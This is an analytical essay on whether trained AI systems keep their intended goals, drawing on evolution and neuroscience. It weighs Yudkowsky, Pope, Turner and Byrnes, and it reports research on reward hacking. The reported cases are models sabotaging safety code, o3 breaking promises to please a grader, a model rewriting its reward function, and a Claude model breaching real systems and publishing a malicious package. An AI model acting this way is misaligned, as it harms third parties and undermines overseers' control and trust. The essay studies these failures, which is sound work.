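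Zador and colleagues argue that because the brain has separate areas for language and reasoning, models built around language may reach limits that language tests won't reveal. They also say that attention in transformers draws on a principle of the cortex, and that each major advance in AI began with a specific finding in neuroscience. The history of attention and of temporal-difference learning doesn't support a claim this strong about every major advance.

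But the paper is more useful than most earlier forecasts, because anyone can check whether a robot has made an omelet. Zador and colleagues also give a schedule. They think researchers could build a rough model of a mouse brain on brain-like chips within five years. Within ten to twenty years, they hope for robots that adapt to ordinary human surroundings and a supercomputer that does the work of today's large clusters on less than a kilowatt.

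People will disagree about what counts as "scaling alone." If a robot washes the dishes in 2029 using a large transformer, better hands and a lot of practice, one side will say that ordinary methods worked and the other that the hands were the missing idea. A fairer test is whether the successful robots use the principles in the paper, such as learning that continues on the job and fast reflexes beneath slower planning. Even if they do, engineers might have arrived at these principles without neuroscience, since anyone who builds robots soon discovers that robots need to react quickly.

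### Verdicts

Cannell correctly predicted that general learning from data would beat hand-designed modules. He also expected the winning systems to be organized like the brain, but he was wrong about the details. His critic predicted separate designs for vision and language, which was also wrong.

Yudkowsky's warning about analogies is good advice, not a forecast. His sentence about how closely a network must resemble a brain was wrong if it was a prediction. His view that engineers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it was also wrong.

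Zador's and Marcus's doubts about deep learning without more built-in structure failed for language, mathematics and programming. They are *unresolved* for robots.

Mahowald and colleagues were right that predicting text would not be enough for reliable reasoning, but so far the verdict looks like *right result, wrong reason*. Training with a new reward fixed much of the problem without a separate module for thought. The verdict should change if researchers find that reasoning models form distinct language and reasoning networks during training.

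The three gaps in the 2026 paper are unresolved. The physical one will probably be the first to get a clear answer.

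## What human brains suggest about whether trained systems keep their intended goals

Cannell and Zador argued about how much of people's knowledge comes from the genome. A similar argument about people's desires has become important in alignment. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, yet most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible. If AI training works like evolution, developers who reward one thing may get a system that pursues another.

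### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he cofounded. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Natural selection favored one thing in our ancestors, inclusive fitness, which measures how well an animal spreads its genes, either directly or through relatives.
2. This produced people who want food, sex and friends. Such desires used to lead to descendants, but people don't pursue fitness for its own sake.
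3. The difference mattered little for a long time. Even farming, some 40,000 years into the 50,000-year rise of modern humans, didn't break the link between desires and fitness. Contraception and other technology came later, too quickly for natural selection to respond.
4. Experience tends to correct a false belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that produced the right behavior in every past situation but produces the wrong behavior in a new one.
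5. Gradient descent also adjusts a system until its outward behavior scores well, so the same thing should happen to AI.

Yudkowsky concludes, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." He expects an AI to behave well in training and then pursue other goals when its abilities reach far beyond the situations it was trained in. He doesn't argue that the AI will want any particular thing, only that it probably won't want what the developers intended.

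Yudkowsky expected critics to reply that gradient descent differs from natural selection, and answered that they were ignoring the only observed case of an outer process producing general intelligence. But one case is not much evidence for a general rule. The prediction is also hard to test, because he expects many of the problems to appear first in systems that are already dangerous, and so doesn't find good behavior by weaker models very reassuring.

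### Whether evolution failed

Some critics deny that humans are a failure by evolution's standard. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell points out that human intelligence enormously increased our ancestors' reproductive success. He argues that if intelligence often turned a species away from reproduction, there should be ruins left by intelligent species that died out. Nobody has found any, though this may only show that such intelligence is rare.

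Kaj Sotala makes a different objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). Natural selection favored particular traits, such as liking sweet food, and people still have them. If the comparison with evolution holds, he writes, AIs should be more likely to "just do the thing they were selected for".

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, doubts that people really want reproductive fitness. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), he points out that if they did, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. Most countries now have fewer than the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population steady. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, adds that people who could move their minds into computers would have little reason to keep their DNA.

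Whether natural selection succeeded with humans has no factual answer, because natural selection didn't intend anything. People will say that it worked if they count survival as success, but not if they count the pursuit of fitness. It is more useful to ask whether training an AI resembles evolution.

### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thinks it doesn't. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023), he compares people and AI systems at three levels:

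| What this level does | In a person | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of neurons | Activity of artificial neurons |

Natural selection acts on the genome, which sets up the brain's learning rules and reward circuits. Each person then acquires values from experience, and the next generation has to learn them again. Gradient descent instead changes the weights, which is where an AI's learned values would be. Pope therefore thinks learning within one lifetime, rather than natural selection, is the right comparison for training.

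He adds that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, so natural selection could not favor reward circuits that made people value it. He compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by controlling only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about human values.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also rejects the idea that evolution trained people in one environment and then released them into another, since modern people grow up in the modern world. Ancient and modern people are like two copies of a model trained from scratch on different data. Two such copies usually differ from each other more than a single trained model changes when its surroundings do. Treating ancient and modern people as one model therefore makes AI look less stable than it is.

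Pope has a separate explanation for the burst of human technology, which is that culture preserves some of what each generation learns. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Most animals lose all of that learning at death. If human culture preserves even one part in 10,000, it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers already put most of their computation into the learner itself, so Pope sees no similar untapped gain for them. He says AI progress might still speed up suddenly if AI does AI research, but that evolution is no guide to how that would go.

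Pope concluded that forecasters of AI's rate of progress should stop citing evolution altogether. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. In a comment on the *Response*, Pope said he meant arguments that use the sudden human gain in ability as evidence that AI will have one, and arguments that try to rescue evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI. Those still include most uses of the comparison.

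Pope is right that evolution and training act on different things, and this greatly weakens step 5. Evolution still shows that a process can select strongly for one result and produce minds that pursue others, but it doesn't show how likely that is when developers can adjust the mind itself.

### Shard theory

If a lifetime is the right comparison, it matters how people come to value things. In 2022, Pope and Alex Turner proposed an explanation called *shard theory*. A shard is a piece of motivation that forms through rewarded experiences and becomes active in similar situations. A toddler who gets juice from a carton learns to reach for cartons, and later learns to ask a grandparent for cake. According to the theory, many such shards combine and compete as the child grows, and the result is an adult's values. This would explain why somebody can love ice cream, friends and honesty without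 having one overall goal.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) applies this idea to AI. Suppose a developer rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot has been processing trash and bins, so training strengthens whatever led it to pick up the trash. Later the robot learns that a button controls the reward. According to Turner, the robot has no particular reason to press the button, and if it cares about clearing trash, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button instead.

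The mathematics of a simple kind of reinforcement learning, similar to what DeepSeek used for R1, shows when this works. On average, training changes the system's tendency to take an action in proportion to

(how often it takes the action) × (reward for the action − average reward).

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for clearing trash and 10 for pressing a button. If it presses the button once in a million tries, the average reward is about 1. Multiplying the chance of a press by the amount its reward exceeds the average gives 0.000001 × 9 = 0.000009. If it presses the button once in ten tries, the average is 1.9 and the same calculation gives 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.81, which is 90,000 times as large. So a robot that almost never presses the button will hardly learn to, but a few accidental presses early on could change that. Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can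 understand what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

Other learning methods work out which actions would bring the most reward, including actions the system has never tried. Turner later restricted the claim to methods that don't plan this way. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites Gwern Branwen's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. People also plan, and Turner accepts that some people care about reward itself, though he expects this to be a weaker motive in most learners.

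Turner and Yudkowsky both observe that selecting for fitness did not produce people who pursue fitness. Yudkowsky concludes that developers can't rely on a reward function to give an AI the goal they want. Turner agrees that the reward function won't become the AI's goal, but thinks developers can still use rewards to build good motives.

### Byrnes's designer

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor comparison for training, but he is much less optimistic. He instead imagines a designer called Ev who, about 100,000 years ago, gives people a powerful learning algorithm and some inborn drives, such as a liking for sweetness and a dislike of pain. She tests them in Africa, where they have plenty of descendants, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

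Ev corresponds to AI developers, and a human lifetime corresponds to training, as Pope wanted. But people still behave in ways she did not foresee. They have invented video games and birth control, and some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Their drives worked in the test, but people changed their world so much that the same drives led to these behaviors.

Byrnes thinks this could happen with an AI that generates new ideas, judges which are good, and keeps building on those without help. In January 2025 he thought publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree. He thinks much of the disagreement about alignment comes from people imagining different kinds of AI. Optimists tend to picture a model that people supervise closely, while pessimists tend to picture a system that learns by itself for a long time.

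The optimists' best argument is that it's easier to know what you want than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still oppose making one. An AI that has learned human preferences could therefore apply them to things nobody can do yet, and it could ask when unsure. Byrnes replies that this assumes the AI's motives will stay the same as it learns new concepts and discovers new options. He thinks close supervision would help a lot, but he doubts that people could keep up.

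### Sweet taste in each account

Yudkowsky's favorite example is ice cream, which has more sugar, salt and fat together than anything our ancestors ate. Suppose the brain rewards food according to its nutrition plus a tenth of its sweetness. Meat with a nutrition of 12 and no sweetness scores 12, and honey with a nutrition of 10 and a sweetness of 5 scores 10.5, so the more nutritious food gets the higher reward. Then somebody invents a dessert with a nutrition of 1 and a sweetness of 200, which scores 21, more than either.

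Sweetness was useful only as a sign of energy, but the brain rewards it for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyze the same problem in AI in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They point out that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe will help them get it.

For a programming model, the equivalent of sweetness is passing tests. Working code usually passes, but so does some code that cheats. The four accounts lead to different expectations:

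| Account | Why people eat ice cream | What to expect from a model rewarded for passing flawed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Selection for fitness produced a taste for sugar and fat | Once it is much more capable, it pursues something its developers didn't intend |
| Pope | Eating it triggers reward circuits, so people learn to want it | It cheats if training rewarded cheating |
| Turner | Reward strengthened many separate habits involving food | It keeps the habits that earned reward, but doesn't seek reward for its own sake |
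| Byrnes | People with a sweet tooth invented better sweets | It finds new ways to satisfy its reward as it gets more freedom |

Pope's advice is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions they don't fully understand.

Cocaine acts on the brain's reward system far more directly than food does, yet most people who know this don't want to take it. Turner takes that as evidence that learners don't automatically pursue reward. Byrnes agrees about individuals, but thinks that over centuries societies drift toward things that satisfy inborn drives more directly, such as social media and fentanyl.

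### What models learn from flawed rewards

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested what happens when training rewards cheating. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods could pass the tests. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared.

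Pope was right that rewarding bad actions causes trouble, but the trouble spread much further than his ice cream example suggests, since learning to like ice cream doesn't lead people to sabotage their colleagues. The effect of the instructions fits shard theory well. Both models were rewarded for cheating, but only one had learned to cheat while treating it as wrong. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't explain why a sentence in the instructions should matter.

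*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models pursue reward. A model that pursues reward usually behaves like one that tries to help, so the researchers gave two copies of each model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents with these two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

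They used two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The tests also covered arbitrary choices of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tests, o3's choices increasingly matched the grader's preferences as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, its choices changed comparatively little. A separate experiment compared the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to exploit flaws in its reward. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original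 model's behavior by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

These results count against the evolution argument in one respect, because o3 moved closer to pursuing its score as training continued. Yudkowsky thinks that training on an exact score won't produce an AI that pursues that score, just as natural selection never gave people the goal of fitness. Pope's explanation fits the results better, since a language model has a concept of graders and our ancestors had no concept of fitness. But this isn't reassuring, because o3 also had a concept of what its developers wanted and often followed the grader instead. *AGI Ruin* also warns about this possibility, arguing that a powerful AI that cared about its reward signal would try to take control of that signal.

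The results also challenge Turner's 2022 argument that a learner develops other motives before it knows anything about reward. He has since withdrawn that argument for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did. But he distinguishes caring about the reward signal itself from finding unintended ways to score well, which models often do. By his definition, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward. The promise experiment doesn't test that choice, because the late version of o3 finished the task when it believed the grader would reward it. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

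The most direct test so far favors Turner. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly blatant cheating, starting with political flattery. They then gave the model access to its own reward function, which it rewrote in fewer than one trial in 500.

### Claude's break-ins

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines what capable models did outside a planned experiment. Four Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests in which they had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as bad.

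In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that programmers use to install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1% of it to be real.

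The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with changes. When they added stronger signs of a real network just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it continued to act outside the test's boundaries in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. When it was told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, it no longer uploaded the package by its original route. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

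Anthropic describes this as recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. The concealment finding needs some qualification because Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers when questioned. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when told its answer was private, and 13% otherwise. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and METR had not yet completed an independent investigation.

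None of this looks much like Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would abandon its trained goal, since Mythos 5 pursued its assigned goal too hard. The fading effect of the reminder fits shard theory, which holds that a situation activates some motives more than others. Many hours of hacking would keep the motive to finish the task strongly activated. But a simpler explanation, compatible with all four accounts, is that models tend to continue whatever they have been doing.

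The incidents also support part of Byrnes's worry, since the models worked for hours without supervision in a situation their developers had not foreseen. But the incidents are not a full test of it, because the models weren't learning permanently from what they did.

The evidence for Pope's account is mixed. Anthropic looked through its training for a cause of the biased reasoning and found no single one. The biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, so the developers couldn't simply stop rewarding it, but extra alignment training reduced it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly this time, that the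 test was simulated.

### Verdicts

Yudkowsky predicted that AI will stop pursuing its intended goals once it becomes far more capable. This prediction is *unresolved*. The failures of 2025 and 2026 mostly came from models that followed a flawed reward or an assigned task too closely, which is a different problem from the one he predicted.

Pope's comparison with a human lifetime has explained these results better than the comparison with evolution has. His forecast that alignment methods would mostly keep working as AI improved is also unresolved. Results from the newer Claude models are encouraging, but the o3 experiment doesn't test the forecast, because the versions of o3 it used had no safety training.

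Turner's prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue reward is also unresolved. One of his reasons was wrong for language models, so his argument now depends on the others.

Byrnes's prediction about AI that keeps learning without supervision is unresolved until developers build such systems and leave them running.

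## Whether safe AI would need the brain's social drives

Byrnes thinks people care about one another because evolution built particular circuits into the brain. He worries about AI that learns without supervision because an AI with no equivalent to those circuits could understand kindness perfectly well and still have no motive to be kind.

### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts in a series of 15 posts from 2022, which he summarized in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*. The *learning subsystem* takes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Byrnes says it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are random early in life and become useful only through experience. The *steering subsystem* is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain. It contains reflexes and drives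 specified by the genome, and it sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents the same division and describes the steering subsystem as a mostly fixed set of rules.

A mouse runs for cover when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape might be a bird. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this reflex on the visual cortex. The cortex learns its own way of representing the world, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent birds. The mouse's brainstem therefore has its own crude visual system.

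Desires for learned things need another step. A child who has never seen a cake doesn't want one. When she first tastes it, her brainstem responds to the sugar and sends a reward, which makes whatever her cortex was representing at that moment more attractive. Later, just thinking of cake can motivate her. Byrnes thinks friendship and justice ultimately get their appeal from the steering subsystem too, through *social instincts*. How this happens is harder to explain, because no sense organ detects a friend's disappointment the way the tongue detects sugar.

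Byrnes points out that the telencephalon, which consists mostly of the parts he thinks learn from scratch, makes up 87% of a human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 51% of a chicken's and 22% of a frog's. Recent atlases of brain cells also fit his theory. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types. That makes sense if evolution enlarged the learning parts by repeating a few designs and built the steering parts one special circuit at a time. But neither finding shows that the cortex starts out random, a claim that psychologists who believe in innate modules, such as Steven Pinker, would probably reject.

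### Which drives an AI would have

Byrnes sorts the drives an AI might have into three groups:

| Kind of drive | Examples | Whether developers would include it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps an interest in human language | Yes, because the AI wouldn't work without it |
| Human, but not needed for intelligence | Compassion, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger | Only if somebody works out how it functions and persuades them to add it |
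| Not found in people | Raising a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Probably, because this is the work they want done |

His argument depends on compassion belonging in the second group. His main evidence is that some sociopaths are highly intelligent. They understand science and other people, carry out elaborate plans, and can answer questions about ethics correctly without caring about the answers. This shows that a human brain can be intelligent without being compassionate. It doesn't show how often that would happen in a machine, and Byrnes thinks even sociopaths have some social instincts.

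Rewarding an AI for raising a bank balance would work at first, because a weak system can raise it only in ways its developers expect. A more capable system might borrow the money or break into the bank's computers.

Jeff Hawkins similarly divides the brain into two parts, but he argued in his 2021 book that AI would not be a catastrophic risk, because a machine modeled on the cortex alone would have no goals or values of its own. Byrnes replied that nobody plans to build only a cortex, because developers want AI to do things. He says that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. Byrnes has the better argument, since the danger depends on which goals developers add to the cortex.

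### The forecast about language models

Language models are not built this way, and Byrnes agrees that they mostly aren't ruthless. He explains why in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026). ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. To accomplish impressive things, an AI needs some way to find the right actions, and he thinks only two work in practice. One is *imitation*, in which the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. The other is *consequentialism*, in which it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them.

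According to Byrnes, language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, and most of the people they imitate are not ruthless. A consequentialist system is ruthless unless somebody finds a way to prevent it, because it looks for whatever works. If its developers punish lying, for example, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

He concludes that language models will not become superintelligent while they depend on imitation, because they can't get far beyond what people already know. In his view, developers could overcome this limit only by making the models much more consequentialist, which would also make them ruthless. He thinks a different, more brain-like kind of AI is more likely to reach superintelligence first.

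To explain this limit, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented writing, farming and science. He doubts the models could, because they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would build up. A method that worked would have to judge ideas by their results, and over the centuries it would replace most of what the models had learned from human text.

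The weakest part of Byrnes's 2025 forecast is its estimate of the hardware that brain-like AI would need. He guessed that such AI would match people after training on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. PaLM, a Google model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹. Spread over the billion-second lifetime that Cotra used, this comes to 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below the range Carlsmith considered plausible for the brain. A reader also pointed out that storing 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card.

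His timeline is vague. In early 2026 he expected brain-like superintelligence in 5 to 25 years, but said it might come sooner or later.

Byrnes bases his main forecast on the brain's design and its learning rule, since he thinks the cortex uses a powerful method that nobody has discovered. The closest earlier case is Hawkins's forecast that intelligent machines would need a new theory of the cortex. That forecast failed for language, mathematics and programming. Byrnes had the advantage of knowing what language models could already do, so he only had to predict where their abilities would stop.

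### What language models had done by December 2026

In 2025 Byrnes argued that a fairly simple secret of intelligence might still be undiscovered. His analogy was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He noted that nobody had proved it, despite a million-dollar prize, but that the proof might still turn out to be simple.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

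So language models can help produce major results that nobody knew before. How much this counts against Byrnes depends on what the people and the model each contributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A few months earlier, in August, METR found in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that people were discovering security flaws much faster than before and mathematical results somewhat faster, but saw no dramatic change in the discovery of optimizations.

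Byrnes had already answered this kind of evidence in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026). He complained that some enthusiasts are so impressed by models answering very hard exam questions that they forget what the models can't do. His example was writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue, all without any human help. He thought the models of the time fell "wildly, comically short" of this.

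That test is clear, but a model could become very dangerous long before passing it, and almost no individual person could pass it. A better early sign would be a model continuing research for months without a person choosing the direction.

Readers also objected that developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so imitation may explain less of what models can do. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) covers this later training, described there as a "thin layer" of consequentialism. The interviewer had contacted Byrnes after noticing how capable Anthropic's programming agent had become while remaining friendly.

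The layer may be getting thicker, since o3, without safety training, moved closer to pursuing its score as reinforcement learning continued. This is roughly what Byrnes would expect if developers pushed language models beyond imitation. He accepts that his argument for ruthlessness doesn't apply perfectly to current language models, and says it applied even less to earlier ones. The evidence from 2026 therefore fits the route to superintelligence that he considered less likely, in which language models themselves become more consequentialist. But extra alignment training made newer Claude models less reckless, so more reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make models more ruthless.

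Other researchers also expect language models to fall short, including Yann LeCun and the OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that even if they are right, the replacement could arrive soon. He uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. If an approach has led for T years, the chance that something equally important arrives within the next t years is

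t ÷ (T + t).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance is 3 ÷ 12 = 25% within three years and 50% within nine. The same formula gives about 36% within five years and 74% within 25, so Byrnes's range isn't strange. But one gap between inventions is very little evidence. Alexander also expects companies to stick with language models for as long as larger ones keep getting better, which would delay a brain-like alternative.

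### Cannell on empathy

Jacob Cannell also believes that the brain learns nearly everything, but he is more hopeful about giving an AI good motives. When a reader of his 2015 essay suggested that human emotions depend on the body, he agreed that the brain's reward system probably depends on it in complicated ways. But he thought engineers could reverse-engineer empathy without copying the biology exactly. They would learn the main principles of how people acquire values, then use them to improve methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. If someone keeps choosing a longer walk through the park, the system might infer that they like trees.

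The argument for giving AI social drives is supported by an analogy with convolutional networks, which worked after engineers borrowed a small part of the visual cortex's design and ignored the rest. Perhaps empathy has a similarly useful core. But engineers could measure whether a network recognized more digits, and it is much harder to tell whether an AI cares about people or has learned to act as if it does. Being able to infer what people want also doesn't make a system want to help them, since a swindler needs the same skill.

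Byrnes doesn't think engineers must copy every detail either. He hopes to discover how social instincts work and write a reward function that does the same job. The two disagree mainly about how hard this will be, and neither has a working example.

### Imitating people

Optimists can also argue that developers don't need to understand empathy, because models trained on human text pick up human concepts and norms. A language model produces the words it predicts, so one that has learned that a considerate person would apologize will tend to apologize. People can't imitate one another this directly, because predicting what a friend will say involves expecting certain sounds, whereas saying it requires commands to the muscles of the throat. Byrnes therefore thinks that this kind of imitation doesn't exist in any animal. The optimists' argument depends on language models having a different learning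 rule from brains.

The dispute is over what happens when models go beyond their training text. One reader replied to Byrnes that people also invent things by pursuing results, but their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. A model that imitated people well enough might keep those restraints as it invented things. Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He said a model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but not how Joe changes in between. Training it on the diaries of 1,000 such students, he argued, would teach it category theory and the usual misunderstandings, but not how to make sense of a completely unfamiliar subject.

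The Riemann proof makes such a sharp limit less plausible, though finding a proof is not the same as building up a new field over many years. There is also some evidence that human norms survive further training. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, giving the model permission to cheat prevented most of its other misbehavior, so what it had learned about right and wrong from text seems to have affected what it learned from the rewards. But the experiment also shows how easily a bad reward can undo good behavior.

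### Similar representations and different goals

Artificial networks and brains sometimes represent the world in similar ways, in both vision and language. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some brain recordings of people processing language. The fact that AI already shares many human concepts does not show that it will come to share human values.

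A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a system scores each plan by how much profit and harm it expects:

score = (weight on profit × profit) + (weight on harm × harm)

Plan A brings 10 units of profit and 8 of harm, while plan B brings 6 of profit and no harm. A system that gives profit a weight of 1 and harm a weight of −1 scores A at 2 and B at 6, so it chooses B. A system that gives harm a weight of 0 instead scores them at 10 and 6, so it chooses A. Both systems represent profit and harm in the same way, so comparing those representations with brain recordings would not distinguish the two systems. A third system that gave harm a weight of 1 would seek it out, using the same concept of harm.

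Byrnes makes the same point in philosophical terms. He argues that the cortex learns what *is* the case by learning to predict sensory input, and that no amount of such knowledge implies what *ought* to be. He also mentions a course that tried to teach psychopaths empathy. One of its teachers later concluded that the course had mainly made them better at faking empathy.

Shared concepts are still useful, because developers can't teach a system to avoid harm in new situations if it has no concept of harm. But brain-like representations are evidence about a system's design, and they don't show that its goals are good. Even that evidence is weak, since an untrained network can resemble parts of the visual cortex.

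### The NeuroAI roadmap

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) collects the main proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer. It groups most of them under three problems: *robustness*, or coping with unexpected situations; *specification*, or getting a system to do what people mean; and *assurance*, or checking that it does. Some proposals instead aim to simulate a human mind, which might help with all three.

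| Proposal | Aim | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Copy how the senses represent the world | Robustness | Design |
| Train models on brain activity and behavior, then give them virtual bodies | Simulation | Design |
| Simulate brains in biological detail | Simulation | Design |
| Build larger versions of psychologists' models of thinking | Simulation, assurance | Design |
| Train AI partly on brain recordings | Specification, robustness | Design |
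| Work out what the brain's learning and reward systems aim for | Specification | Motivation |
| Study AI with methods from neuroscience | Assurance | None, since it borrows only tools |

Only the proposal about learning and reward deals directly with where goals come from, and it is the closest to what Byrnes wants.

Mineault and colleagues were cautious about the whole list. Many of the proposals still existed mainly as white papers, blog posts and short talks. They thought detailed brain simulations were probably many years away and would waste a lot of computing power. But copying only the brain's general principles might leave out whatever makes people safe, so they recommended working at several levels of detail at once. They also preferred methods that improve safety without making AI much more capable.

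They regarded people as a good model only in some respects, since people fight wars and favor their own groups. They warned that even copying an admirable person such as Gandhi might go wrong, because small errors or different experiences could change the result. They proposed copying selected strengths, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate. That is sensible, but it requires knowing which features of the brain produce those strengths, and they admitted that this is very hard to predict.

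Results since 2024 have been modest. Gokce and colleagues trained a small vision model partly on brain recordings, which made very little difference, though they weren't testing safety. Brain maps have become cheaper, but the best simulations are still of flies. Byrnes supports research on reading an AI's thoughts but doubts it would be enough for a brain-like system. Such a system might have millions of concepts and keep changing them, and a developer who paused to inspect them could lose to a less careful competitor. Nobody has worked out the reward function behind human compassion, so developers can't yet copy it.

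### Verdicts

Byrnes's forecast that a brain-like design, rather than language models, will become the most dangerous AI is *unresolved*. Mathematical results from 2026 make one of his reasons less convincing, because language models helped extend human knowledge further than he seemed to expect.

His claim that brain-like AI would be ruthless without specially designed drives is also unresolved, as is Cannell's view that engineers can reproduce empathy without copying the biology. None of the eight earlier cases tested a prediction about motivation. DeepMind's work on reward learning came closest, but it was about how a system learns from rewards and didn't cover which rewards would make it kind.

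The argument from imitation has held up for ordinary use of today's language models, but it was not really a prediction based on the brain. It is too early to judge the roadmap's proposals, since work on most of them has hardly begun.
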